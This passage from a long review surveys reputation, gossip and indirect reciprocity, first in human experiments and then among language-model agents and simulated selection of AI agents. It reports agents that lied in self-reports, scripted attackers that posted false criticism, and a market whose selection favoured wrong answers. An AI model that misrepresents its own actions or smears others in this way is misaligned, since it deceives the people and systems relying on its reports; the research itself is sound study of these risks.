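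In a related experiment, groups alternated between the two games for sixteen rounds, and contributions to the pool stayed high. When the experimenters announced that only public goods rounds would follow, contributions collapsed, so participants had not acquired a lasting habit of contributing. Cooperation could collapse in the same way in systems where an AI agent, or its principal, can tell when the agent's record no longer matters.

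Some people give even when they can't gain from it. Bolton and colleagues cite an experiment by Engelmann and Fischbacher in which only half of the participants could build a reputation at any time. Most of the evidence pointed to strategic giving, but participants without a reputation to build also favoured helpers to some extent.

Reputations also carried over between groups and activities. In one of the experiments that Milinski reviews, donors rewarded people who had contributed to another group's pool as readily as those who had contributed to their own. In another, donors rewarded people for giving to UNICEF, and participants gave far less when nobody could see it. An AI agent's good record in one marketplace might win it customers in another. But if people don't consider where a reputation comes from, a dishonest agent could build one where little is at stake and use it where it could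 steal more.

### Gossip against the record

In *Gossip as an alternative for direct observation in games of indirect reciprocity* (2007), Sommerfeld, Krambeck and colleagues had 14 groups of nine students play a game to test whether gossip transmits reputations. It did, but it also influenced students who could already see their partner's record. According to a popular account, *Facts prove no match for gossip* (2007), some donors rewarded a partner they could see had been consistently mean because they had heard positive gossip, and others refused a partner with a good record because of malicious gossip. Sommerfeld commented that somebody who already has the full information should, rationally, not care about gossip.

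In everyday life it may be sensible to listen to others anyway, because they have usually seen things the listener has not, but in the experiment this habit misled people. Users of an agent registry could make the same mistake, so an accurate public record would not fully protect an honest agent from a smear.

Several gossip statements about a person are more useful than one. Milinski cites a follow-up study, *Multiple gossip statements and their effect on reputation and trustworthiness* (Sommerfeld, Krambeck and Milinski, 2008), and reports that multiple statements convey a person's reputation fairly reliably. They also strongly influenced whether people entrusted money to the person described.

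*Gossip Versus Punishment* (Wu, Balliet and Van Lange, 2016) compared gossip with fines. Participants played four rounds of a public goods game. Some could send notes about group members to those members' future partners, and some could spend points to deduct three times as many from others. The option to gossip raised both cooperation and earnings. The option to punish had no overall effect on cooperation but lowered earnings.

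Punishment reduced earnings because every point spent on it destroyed four in total, while a note takes nothing from anyone directly. The finding on cooperation is less certain, because punishment did raise contributions in the last two rounds and might have done better in a longer game.

Punishment and reputation can also work together. In another experiment that Milinski reviews, participants punished each other much less once they could also refuse to help people with bad reputations. When they did punish, they mostly targeted the worst free riders, and groups gained more from cooperating.

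### Outside the laboratory

For *Powering up with indirect reciprocity in a large-scale field experiment*, Yoeli, Hoffman and colleagues (2013) worked with a utility company that wanted customers to join a programme for preventing blackouts. The programme is a public good, since everybody benefits from a stable supply whether or not they take part. Making participation observable tripled it among 2,413 people, an effect more than four times that of the $25 the company had previously offered.

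The experiment shows that people in a real setting can behave differently when others can see what they do, at least when the favour asked is small. Yoeli and colleagues also found evidence that concern for reputation caused the effect. But the increase in sign-ups doesn't show that the people who signed up later received more help from others, which selection would depend on.

Small stakes also limit most of the laboratory results. Bolton and colleagues' participants became much less generous to strangers when the cost of helping rose from 25 to 75 cents. That increase changed the ratio of cost to benefit as well as the sum at risk, so it doesn't show what people would do if the cost and the benefit were both a thousand times larger. Still, it suggests that a high rate of helping in a game played for cents is a poor guide to how people behave in expensive transactions.

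Short games with a known end also can't show whether a reputation system stays stable once people have had months to look for weaknesses. Helping was lowest in the last round in ten of Bolton and colleagues' twelve sessions. The experimenters supplied accurate records for free. Participants couldn't switch names to escape a bad reputation or invent witnesses, two attacks that a market of AI agents would have to withstand.

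The games also reduce reputation to whether somebody gave money. *Four Puzzles of Reputation-Based Cooperation* (Giardini, Balliet and colleagues, 2021) reviews studies of how people judge one another in actual communities. In Dominica, the simple models of indirect reciprocity didn't capture how people acquired reputations. A comparison of Dominica with Peru suggested that a reputation for economic competence affected cooperation in more situations than a reputation for generosity did. Customers of AI agents may also care more about how well an agent does its work than about how it treats other agents, in which case a competent defector could keep its customers.

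People outside the laboratory can also usually choose their partners, whereas most of these experiments assigned them at random. Giardini and colleagues describe a separate family of models, called competitive altruism, in which individuals compete to be chosen. An agent with a poor record can then lose the whole relationship, which is a larger penalty than one refused request. But people may also discount good deeds that they think someone did only to look good, and an anonymous game that shows only a list of past gifts gives them little reason to suspect this.

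## Experiments with language-model agents

Experimenters can vary both what language-model agents know and what they want, whereas with human donors they can vary only what the donors know. They can also run the same population of agents with and without a reputation system. The following experiments test behaviour rather than selection, because the experimenters did not copy the successful agents.

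### Gossip among agents told to be selfish

Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, tested whether gossip can sustain cooperation among agents instructed to care only about their own payoff. In their system, ALIGN, nine agents play a donation game with b = 5 and c = 1. Each of the 36 rounds pairs one donor with one recipient. Every pair meets exactly once, which rules out direct reciprocity, and each agent makes only four decisions as a donor.

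After each round, the recipient posts a short message about the donor to a log that all agents can read. The recipient must choose one of five tones for the message: praising, neutral, mocking, complaining or critical.

Zhu and colleagues first worked out when selfish agents should help. They looked for subgame-perfect equilibria, which are sets of strategies that no agent can gain by abandoning at any point in the game. The answer depends on the horizon and on what others learn:

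- If everyone knows which round is the last, nobody has a reason to help in that round. Nobody then has a reason to help in the round before it either, and so on back to the first. Universal refusal is the only equilibrium, even if all agents see every act.
- If the game has no fixed end but only the recipient learns what the donor did, refusing has no later consequences. Universal refusal is again the only equilibrium.
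- If the game has no fixed end and all agents see every act or read honest reports, cooperation can also be an equilibrium, provided that the discount factor γ is at least c/b.

The last condition comes from comparing two streams of income. A donor that helps, and then alternates between receiving and giving, gets

−c + γb − γ²c + … = (γb − c)/(1 − γ²),

while a donor that refuses gets nothing from then on. With b = 5 and c = 1, helping is better if γ is above 0.2. But universal refusal remains an equilibrium too, so the theory doesn't predict which of the two a group of agents will reach.

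The strategy in the gossip proof has the same flaw as image scoring. Recipients report every refusal, so a donor that refuses to help a known defector gets no help from then on. Excusing such refusals, as the standing strategy does, would fix the proof without changing the threshold.

In the experiment, each population ran on a single model, and γ was 0.99. The table shows how often donors helped, averaged over five runs:

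| Model | No gossip | Gossip | Gossip, known last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking off | 0% | 94% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking on | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 2% |
| Kimi K2 | 0% | 73% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% | 0% |

Gossip raised cooperation with all eight models. In the first two columns, the experimenters told agents in the prompt that the game would continue indefinitely, but stopped it after 36 rounds. The last two columns therefore differ only in what the agents were told about the end, and for most models this determined whether they cooperated.

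Some models also helped less when future payoffs counted for less. When Zhu and colleagues lowered γ to 0.1, which is below the threshold, donors using DeepSeek-V3.1 with thinking enabled never helped, and those using o4-mini helped 1% of the time. At γ = 0.5, the rates were 80% and 97%. GPT-4o mini helped every time at both values. Its agents needed gossip to cooperate fully, but they cooperated whether or not it benefited them, so other agents could exploit them.

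Zhu and colleagues conclude that models with stronger reasoning cooperate when cooperation serves their interests. They classify the last four models in the table as reasoning models, but only DeepSeek-V3.1 and o4-mini followed the theory closely. Kimi K2 still helped 52% of the time at γ = 0.1. The classification is also doubtful for Qwen3-235B, because *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) describes its instruction-tuned version as having no thinking mode.

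ALIGN also includes a small market where six sellers choose between high and low quality and six buyers post reviews. High quality costs the seller more to produce, and buyers can pay more for a customised product, which is worth buying only if the quality is high. With DeepSeek-V3.1 in thinking mode, reviews raised the share of high-quality products from 11% to 99%, and sellers and buyers both earned more. When sellers ran on Kimi K2, reviews raised the share from 26% to 99%, but the sellers' earnings fell from 1.05 to 0.76 per round because buyers chose the customised product only 38% of the time.

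### Defectors, liars and one-bit reports

Zhu and colleagues then added agents designed to exploit the others. One always refused to help and never posted a message. The other agents helped it less and less as they encountered it and as bad reports about it accumulated.

In a harder test, two attackers always refused to cooperate, praised each other and posted false criticism of everyone else. Selection depends on how the two groups' earnings compare. With most of the eight models, the regular agents still earned more on average than the attackers, which implies that the attackers did at least as well with at least one model.

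In another version, donors could post their own account of what they had done alongside the recipient's message. An honesty rate measures how often these accounts were true. Zhu and colleagues also replaced the messages with a single digit, 1 or 0, and either told the agents that 1 meant approval or left the meaning open. The last three columns show how often donors helped:

| Model | Honesty of self-reports | With self-reports | Digit, agreed meaning | Digit, no agreed meaning |
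|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 91% | 92% | 100% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking off | 88% | 73% | 100% | 87% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 15% | 15% | 81% | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 90% | 71% | 47% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking on | 100% | 100% | 100% | 82% |
| o4-mini | 97% | 94% | 99% | 20% |
| Kimi K2 | 49% | 22% | 56% | 3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 36% | 0% | 36% | 19% |

Cooperation collapsed with three of the eight models under self-reporting, although Zhu and colleagues read the self-report results as a sign of robustness. Llama 4 Maverick fell from 94% to 15% and Qwen3-235B from 69% to zero, even though recipients could still contradict false claims. In one of the required explanations, a Qwen agent argued that defecting and lying were safe in the first round because nobody had a track record yet.

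They add that this dishonesty lowered the liars' long-term payoffs. The populations of liars did earn less, but every agent in them ran on the same model, so nearly all of them refused, and that lowered their income. Selection depends on whether a single liar would earn less than the honest agents around it, which this result doesn't show.

Cooperation fell most when agents had no agreed meaning for the digits. Once the meaning was clear, four models cooperated as much as they had with full messages, or slightly more. The other four cooperated less, by 13 to 33 percentage points, and Zhu and colleagues conclude that a binary signal can't replace gossip in words. The evidence for this is weak, because each condition had only five runs and results varied so much that none of the four drops is clearly larger than chance. A registry that publishes a simple record might therefore work nearly as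 well as written reviews, as long as every agent knows how to read it.

### Reputation among agents that can meet again

*Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes RepuNet, a system in which 20 agents running on GPT-4o mini could choose their partners and meet them repeatedly. After each meeting, an agent described its partner's reputation and its own, giving each a score from −1 to 1. It then decided whether to keep the partner as a contact, and it could gossip about the partner to others.

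Ren and colleagues tried RepuNet in three settings. The first was a Prisoner's Dilemma. In the second, agents decided whether to join a voluntary energy-saving programme. In the third, an investor entrusted money to another agent, which could keep to an agreed division of the proceeds or break the agreement. These are the cooperation rates over the last five rounds, averaged over five runs:

| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
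|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation and gossip | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputation only | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip only | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Removing gossip from RepuNet hardly changed the results, so agents must have relied mainly on their own experience of each partner. The results are therefore better evidence for direct reciprocity and partner choice than for indirect reciprocity. The design also limited the effect of gossip, because a listener could drop a contact after hearing gossip but couldn't add one it had only heard about.

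About 90% of the gossip in the energy-saving setting was positive, which Ren and colleagues contrast with human gossip. Agents that rarely criticise each other would be slow to warn others about a defector, although in this setting they could drop a bad partner after meeting it.

Zhu and colleagues object that RepuNet starts with altruists. Some of its agents were indeed told to put collective welfare first, and others to seek their own gain. This mixture can't explain the whole result, because cooperation fell to between 9% and 19% in the populations without RepuNet. But the experiment doesn't show whether reputation would work in a population that starts without altruists. In the mathematical models, too, discriminators can't spread until they are common enough.

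Another explanation is that RepuNet made agents write down how others saw them, which may have encouraged good behaviour, much as a reminder would, even if nobody had acted on the reputations. The experiment doesn't separate the two effects, because the condition without reputations removed both agents' descriptions of themselves and their descriptions of others.

### Which assessment rules language models apply

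A language model can also serve as the judge. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) asked 21 models to label a donor "good" or "bad" based on a short story in which the donor either helps or refuses to help a person in need, who has a good or bad reputation. They combined these four situations with different wordings, contexts and names to produce 43,200 prompts.

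Nearly all the models approved of helping a good recipient and disapproved of refusing one, as all the leading eight do. They disagreed about bad recipients. The table gives the share of donors that a selection of the models called good:

| Model | Helped bad recipient | Refused bad recipient | Refused good recipient | Closest rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 96% | 14% | 0% | image scoring |
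| GPT-4o | 100% | 69% | 20% | simple standing |
| DeepSeek R1 | 84% | 68% | 3% | simple standing |
| Gemma 2 27B | 46% | 1% | 0% | between image scoring and shunning |
| Grok 2 | 72% | 51% | 0% | none |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 27% | 83% | 2% | stern judging |
| Llama 2 7B | 100% | 84% | 85% | none: nearly everyone is good |

Most of the 21 models fell between image scoring and simple standing. Within a family, newer and larger versions tended to be closer to simple standing, so their judgements depended more on who was refused. In Wei and colleagues' test with groups of three, newer models made judgements close to image scoring, but the game was more complicated.

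Some of the extracted rules are based on incomplete sets of answers, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Phi-4 often declined to judge, especially when the donor had refused to help. The analysis left those cases out.

Pires and colleagues then simulated a population of 100 that uses a model's verdicts to judge its members. Each member always helps, always refuses, or helps only those with a good reputation, and members tend to imitate those who earn more. When recipients gained five times what helpers gave up, with 1% error rates and shared opinions, about 96% of interactions were cooperative under stern judging, 75% under simple standing, 51% under image scoring and 24% under shunning. Llama 3.3 70B was the only model close to stern judging, so it supported the most cooperation.

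When each agent instead kept its own opinions and nobody gossiped, Llama 3.3 70B supported almost no cooperation, the least of the models compared. Claude 3.5 Haiku supported a moderate level in both cases.

The figures in the table account for the reversal. If two observers see the same act of help but disagree about the recipient, and both consult Llama 3.3 70B, the one that considers the recipient good will approve of the donor about 73 percentage points more often than the other. For a refusal, the gap is about 80 points in the opposite direction. Each disagreement about a recipient is therefore likely to create another about the donor. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, both gaps are below 15 points, because its verdict depends mostly on the act. Llama 3.3 70B's sensitivity to the recipient's reputation also makes it good at excusing deserved refusals when everyone agrees who deserves them.

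An operator that uses a language model to maintain a shared registry would therefore want a different rule from one whose agents each keep their own records. Telling the model to maximise cooperation doesn't supply the right rule. Pires and colleagues tested four additional instructions on four of the models. When told that their opinions could affect whether others help and that the goal was to maximise cooperation, the models generally moved towards image scoring, which sustains less cooperation than simple standing when opinions are shared. When asked what would happen if everyone judged the same way, Llama 3.1 8B called almost every donor bad, including 98% of those who had helped a good recipient.

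Newer models have since superseded all 21, the latest of which dates from February 2025. Their rules are a poor guide to those of current models, because even closely related models differed. Claude 3.5 Haiku approved of 14% of refusals to help a bad recipient, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet approved of 62%. Llama 3.1 8B approved of 1% and Llama 3.3 70B of 83%. The method is still useful, because an operator can give the same prompts to any new model before relying on it as a judge.

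### Small populations and familiar games

ALIGN's main results come from nine agents and five runs per condition. For Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the standard error of the cooperation rate with gossip was more than 20 percentage points. A group of nine is also an easy case for reputation, because every agent can read everything written about its partner. Zhu and colleagues suggest that agents in larger populations could retrieve only the messages about their current partner, but they didn't test this.

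All agents read the same log, so ALIGN is closer to public assessment than to the private opinions that undermined most of the leading eight strategies. Agents also could not change their names or create new ones.

The donation game and the Prisoner's Dilemma are textbook examples, so models' training data probably included both games and their standard solutions. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that cooperation in ALIGN may depend partly on what models learned in training about reputation, punishment and politeness. Their main prompts also explained how to find an equilibrium. Without this explanation, cooperation fell from 73% to 46% with Kimi K2 and from 94% to 58% with Llama 4 Maverick, but rose from 60% to 91% with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. It changed little with the other five models.

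DeepSeek-V3.1 and o4-mini responded to different discount factors, which is some evidence that these two models, at least, were not merely imitating textbook answers. But an agent that recognises a textbook game and applies its known solution may not recognise the same incentives in a real task, such as deciding how carefully to check another agent's code.

### What the instruction to be selfish changes

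Zhu and colleagues told every agent that it was self-interested, far-sighted and rational. This makes the test of gossip stricter, because general helpfulness can't easily explain the results. It also makes the agents less like deployed ones, whose instructions usually describe a task without mentioning maximising their own payoff.

Huynh and colleagues tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 4.5, in a game without reputations. Six players contribute to a shared pool over ten rounds. If the pool misses its target, everyone loses their remaining money with a known probability. Four of the five models contributed even when this probability was zero and contributing could only lose them money. Neutral wording didn't change this, but telling players that only their own payoff mattered reduced these contributions for most models.

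An agent without that instruction might help whether or not its reputation is at stake, in which case adding a reputation system would change its behaviour less than ALIGN suggests. Huynh and colleagues also found that several models could identify the more profitable strategy when asked, yet contributed about the same amount regardless of which strategy it was. The explanations that agents wrote in ALIGN, many of which mention reputation, are therefore weak evidence of what caused their choices.

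Huynh and colleagues raise another problem with groups of copies of one model. If all the copies cooperate, an observer can't tell whether they are responding to each other or following a fixed habit. ALIGN partly avoids this problem by varying the incentives and adding scripted defectors, but it doesn't show how agents running on different models would treat each other.

### Witnesses that share a model

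Copies of one model are also likely to share its mistakes if particular situations trigger them. ALIGN's agents sometimes posted false reports even without instructions to lie. A recipient running on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite praised a donor for cooperating when the donor had refused, and one running on Qwen3-235B accused a donor of defecting when the donor had helped.

Pires and colleagues' results suggest that errors of judgement follow patterns. Changing only the names in a story, which changed the apparent gender or region of the people, shifted the models' average approval rates by up to almost 10 percentage points. Changing the context shifted approval of refusing to help a bad recipient by almost 40 points. If a model judges an agent unfairly for such a reason, the agent can't expect fairer judgement from another copy of the same model.

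When witnesses are copies of the same model, the errors they share weaken the protection that several reports normally offer. If three witnesses are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong in 2.8% of cases. If half of each witness's errors instead come from situations that mislead every copy of the model, and the rest are independent, the majority is wrong in about 5.8% of cases. Adding more copies cannot bring this below 5%.

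Even if three copies of one model each witness an act and report it honestly, their reports may be little more informative than one, because the copies may make the same mistakes. An attacker that finds a way to mislead one copy could also use it on the others. Witnesses running on different models should help to the extent that their errors differ, but models trained on similar data may still share some errors. An automatic record avoids this problem for facts such as whether a payment arrived, because no model has to interpret what happened.

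## Simulated selection on language-model agents

Unlike ALIGN and RepuNet, a few simulations copy agents based on their success, so they can test whether cooperative agents spread. Their results are also relevant to the dispute over whether AI systems will evolve by natural selection.

### The dispute over AI evolution

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* argues that selection will tend to favour selfish AI agents. In *The Selfish Machine?*, a 2025 reply, Boudry and Friederich find this argument unconvincing as it stands. They point out that evolution is less Darwinian when people direct it from above. A dog breeder, for example, can favour docile animals even if aggressive ones would do better in the wild.

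In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry calls selection a proven way of producing selfish and aggressive creatures, and says it works as well in silicon as in carbon. But he objects that AI systems are still "domesticated, not feral", as he puts it in the title of a 2026 letter.

The letter answers *Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, which distinguishes two kinds of scenario. In "breeder" scenarios, humans decide what counts as success and control which systems reproduce, while in "ecosystem" scenarios, selection arises from the environment. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, the three researchers want the reproduction of AI systems to stay under centralised human control, partly because such systems could pass on acquired traits and improve by design instead of waiting for useful random mutations. Ramsey and Tao (2026) also consider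 evolving AI dangerous, but not because of selfishness, according to their paper's title.

A breeder can copy cooperative agents regardless of their payoffs, so cooperation can spread without benefiting them. In an ecosystem, cooperators spread only if they do better than defectors, and reputation is one way to give them that advantage. Markets for AI agents may fall between these two cases, with many operators each copying whatever has worked for them.

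### A market that selected for wrong answers

The arithmetic market of Pilgrim and colleagues, described earlier, came in two versions. In both, each of the twenty agents started with 1,000 units of currency and received 100 for every answer, right or wrong. One version fined agents 500 for a wrong answer. The other charged them 1 unit per token and ignored mistakes. The table also includes the control with random copying, and all figures are averages over ten runs:

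| | Correct answers, first round | Correct answers, last round | Tokens per answer, first round | Tokens per answer, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charge per token | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Random copying | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

An agent at the starting averages lost more than 200 units a round in either market and went bankrupt after about five rounds. To break even, it had to get 80% of its answers right in the first market or use no more than 100 tokens per answer in the second.

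The second market neither rewarded nor penalized accuracy, yet accuracy collapsed. Pilgrim and colleagues explain this by correlated traits, which change together under selection because they have a common cause. A language model that writes out its working uses more tokens and gets more sums right. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between token use and accuracy was 0.82. It was nearly as strong under random copying, so it came from the model and not from either market. Prompts such as "You are a silent calculator" survived because they saved tokens, although they also led to wrong answers.

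The control indicates how much of each change came from selection. Accuracy rose by 29 points under random copying, about half the rise in the market with fines. This probably overstates how much rewording contributed in that market, because the control replaced two agents per round and the market only 0.74, so prompts in the control were reworded many more times. Final accuracy was significantly higher in the market with fines than in the control, but token use was not. The evidence for selection is strongest in the market that charged for tokens, where accuracy fell even though rewording alone seemed to raise it.

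Applying Pilgrim and colleagues' result to reputation scores is an inference, because they didn't select on one. If a marketplace copies the agents with the highest image scores, it favours prompts that tell an agent to accept every request. If those prompts also make a model less likely to check who is asking, the population will become less careful, even though the score doesn't measure care. A score based on user ratings has a similar weakness, since Pilgrim and colleagues cite evidence that optimising models for human approval makes them flatter users at the expense of accuracy.

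Correlated traits can also help an operator. A market that paid for longer answers would probably have raised accuracy in this experiment. An operator could look for such links in advance by randomly rewording prompts, as in the control, and measuring which other traits change with the score.

### Selection in a donor game

In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had earlier applied selection to agents that could see each other's records. Twelve agents started with 10 units each and played twelve rounds. A donor could give up any share of its resources, and the recipient got twice that amount. The researchers designed the pairings to prevent repeat meetings, although a few seem unavoidable with eleven possible partners and twelve rounds.

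Each donor saw what share of resources the recipient had given away in the previous round, what the recipient's partner in that round had given the round before, and so on, up to three steps back. After the game, the six richest agents survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores and wrote modified strategies of their own. Each run lasted ten generations and used a single model.

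Over five runs per model, average resources rose across generations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, changed little with Gemini 1.5 Flash and fell with GPT-4o. A randomly chosen Claude agent in the first generation planned to start by giving 40%, while one in the tenth planned to start with 62% and give less to anyone who had donated under 24%. For GPT-4o, the opening gift fell from 20% to 6%.

Even with Claude, cooperation rose sharply in only three of the five runs. First-generation agents in those three gave 50%, 53% and 54% on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a population ends in mutual defection if its initial cooperation is below some threshold. This would fit the mathematical models, in which discriminators spread only once they are common enough. But even if initial generosity made no difference, the three most generous runs would be the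 three successful ones by chance one time in ten.

It's also unclear whether selection caused the increase. Claude's new agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while GPT-4o's were less generous. Cooperation could therefore have risen with Claude and fallen with GPT-4o even if the experimenters had picked survivors at random. In the best Claude run, selection favoured the more generous agents in six generations out of ten, hardly more than the five expected by chance. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that they can't rule out a bias in how models rewrite strategies. A control with random survivors, like the one Pilgrim and colleagues later used, would have measured that bias.

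The agents also knew that the best-performing half would survive, and they were prompted to maximise their resources. Some of the change may therefore come from models reasoning about the game. Pilgrim and colleagues prevented such reasoning by not telling their agents the payment rule.

When donors saw only the recipient's last gift instead of a longer chain of gifts, cooperation grew less with Claude, and the modest gains with Gemini disappeared. The longer chain may have helped agents recognise justified refusals, as standing requires, or simply given them a better idea of how generous the population was.

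In another version, donors could also spend resources to destroy twice as much of the recipient's resources. Gemini agents used this option in 14% of encounters and became much poorer. Claude agents became richer on average but used it in only 0.06% of encounters, so if the option helped them, it must have worked mainly as a threat.

### Reputation compared with contracts and mediators

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared reputation with other ways of getting selfish agents to cooperate. The study used six models or settings, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, and told each to maximise its own points. The models played four games: a Prisoner's Dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game between an investor and a business, and a pricing game in which two sellers can undercut each other.

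In the reputation conditions, agents changed partners at random every round and saw what their partners had done in the last three rounds. In one version, they also saw how those partners' earlier partners had behaved. Under mediation, agents could let a third party choose for them according to a published plan, such as cooperating only if everyone delegates. Under contracts, they could agree on payments that depended on what each of them did. The agents themselves proposed and voted on the mediators and contracts.

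The table shows average payoffs on a scale where 0% means that everyone defects and 100% that everyone cooperates:

| | All six models equally common | After simulated selection |
|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, partners' own acts | 32% | not run |
| Reputation, longer chain of acts | 23% | not run |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
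| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

For the last column, Tewolde and colleagues started the models at equal shares of the population and ran 1,000 steps of replicator dynamics, in which models with above-average payoffs gain share. Without a mechanism, selection removed the more cooperative GPT-4o and lowered everyone's payoffs. With repeated play, mediation or contracts, selection removed models that cooperated badly, and the population achieved nearly all the possible gains.

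Tewolde and colleagues conclude that evolutionary pressure makes these mechanisms more effective, but they have no such result for reputation. Their evolutionary calculation needs a table of what each model earns against every other model. No such table exists for reputation, because when partners change and records are visible, an agent's payoff also depends on how its partners have treated third parties. Someone would have to run new games with each new mixture of models.

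Selection could also change how the models ranked. In the public goods game with contracts, Qwen3-30B earned the second-highest payoff when all models were equally common and the second-lowest after selection. An agent's success in today's market may therefore be a poor predictor of its success once its competitors change.

Reputation raised payoffs unevenly. When agents could see their partners' own acts, the average payoff reached 67% in the trust game and 41% in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but only 17% in the public goods game. In the pricing game it was 4%, slightly below the 6% without any mechanism. Showing the longer chain of acts led to lower average payoffs in all four games, although it had seemed to help Vallinder and Hughes's agents. Tewolde and colleagues compare this result to people's preference for simple reputational cues.

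The theory doesn't explain the low cooperation rates. In this Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2, and another round was 80% likely. Tewolde and colleagues prove that this likelihood is enough for cooperation to be an equilibrium, but universal defection is one too. Cooperation even rose when another round was less likely. In the version that showed partners' own acts, it was 32% when the chance of another round was 90% and 54% when the chance was 70%. In ALIGN, by contrast, some models helped less when future payoffs counted for less.

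The models punished defectors but gave little reward for cooperation. They defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners that had defected in the previous round. They also cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record yet. If that pattern held in a real market, newcomers would be treated better than agents with good records, and agents would have little reason to build a record or keep the same name. But the pattern may partly reflect timing, because agents had no record only in the first round, before anyone had seen a defection.

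The experiment enforced every agreement made through contracts and mediators perfectly and for free, while reputation had to work without enforcement. The payoffs don't show this advantage. Contracts look like the better choice where a reliable enforcer exists, but reputation remains relevant where nobody can write the contract, verify performance or collect the payment.

### A selection test with repeated play

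Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) tested four newer models in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies and converted them into programs that played each other for 1,000 rounds. The same two players met throughout, so the study tests direct reciprocity, not reputation.

The selection step was a Moran process, which works in a small population of fixed size. At each step, one agent leaves a copy that replaces a randomly chosen agent, and agents with higher earnings are more likely to be copied. This continues until all twelve agents are of one type. If payoffs made no difference, each type's chance of taking over would equal its initial share of the population, which provides a baseline that Vallinder and Hughes lacked.

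Zúñiga Bolívar tested each of the four models with three styles of prompt. When the three types of agent started in equal numbers, cooperators won most often in ten of the twelve combinations of model and prompt. When eight of the twelve agents started out aggressive, aggression won between 12% and 65% of runs, always less than the 67% expected by chance, so selection worked against aggression even when it started in the majority.

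Errors removed most of this advantage. When each move had a 10% chance of being reversed, an initial aggressive majority won 52% to 77% of runs, and it beat the 67% baseline in three combinations. Prompt wording also mattered. Without errors, an aggressive majority won 12% of runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6's original strategies and 59% after the model criticised and rewrote them. Better-written strategies narrowed the earnings gap between aggressors and cooperators.

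These results may not hold in larger populations. Zúñiga Bolívar cites a 2026 study by Willis and others in which newer models led to worse outcomes among hundreds of agents that copied each other, but does not settle whether population size or the copying method explains the difference. The ranking of models has also changed since Vallinder and Hughes's experiment. OpenAI's GPT-4o was the least cooperative model in that experiment, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative of these four.

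### Power, independence and the choice of what to copy

In all these simulations, agents start on roughly equal terms. Vallinder and Hughes's agents could become richer than others and spend their wealth on punishment, but they all began with 10 units and could gain more only through gifts. The trust game in *CoopEval* gives its two players different roles, but neither can force the other to do anything.

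Unequal power could weaken reputation in the donation game. With b = 5 and c = 1, refusing a bad recipient leaves a donor better off than helping it would, by 1 under simple standing and by 6 under stern judging, if everyone shares the same opinions. If a powerful recipient can retaliate with a loss larger than that, the donor does better by helping. Agents that give in will then earn more than discriminators, which refuse, and selection will remove the discriminators on which the system depends.

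An agent may also be able to do without partners. Suppose that when others refuse to help, it can do the job itself and gain 4.5 instead of 5. It then loses only 0.5 when refused, but must give up 1 to help someone else if it wants to keep its own good reputation. It does better by defecting even if everyone knows its entire record. In general, a reputation system can't deter an agent from defecting if the agent's own resources replace more than b − c of what its partners could give it (4 in this example). The most capable agents are the most likely to pass that threshold, and they may also be the ones that others most need to restrain.

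The simulations also fix in advance the rule for choosing which agents to copy. Real developers can use criteria other than an agent's earnings, and they may copy an agent that cheats outsiders because its users profit. When a developer updates a model, it can also replace every agent running on it at once, whether their records are good or bad. Those records then affect the next generation only if the developer consults them, or if it changes what it copies because it lost enough business when other agents refused to deal with its agents.

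## Seller ratings in online marketplaces

In the donation game, donors give something up to help an agent with a good reputation, but a buyer gives nothing up by picking a well-rated seller. Suppose two sellers each ask $15 for an item worth $20 to the buyer, and one delivers 99% of the time and the other 90%. The buyer can expect to gain $4.80 from the first seller and $3 from the second, so choosing the first is worth $1.80 even if nobody ever learns of the choice.

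### Choosing partners

Roberts, Raihani and colleagues (2021), in *The benefits of being seen to help others*, call this mechanism reputation-based partner choice and say researchers often confuse it with indirect reciprocity. Individuals first help others at a loss to themselves, which shows how able or willing they are to cooperate. Others then choose the most promising helpers as partners in dealings that benefit both sides.

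Partner choice avoids the main weakness of image scoring, because a buyer who rejects a dishonest seller doesn't need a good reputation, and nobody has to judge whether the rejection was justified. Roberts and colleagues point out that even in the donation game, image scoring becomes more stable if donors can choose whom to help. A simple count of good and bad deals may therefore be enough for AI agents that sell services to customers, while agents that do each other favours would need a rule such as standing.

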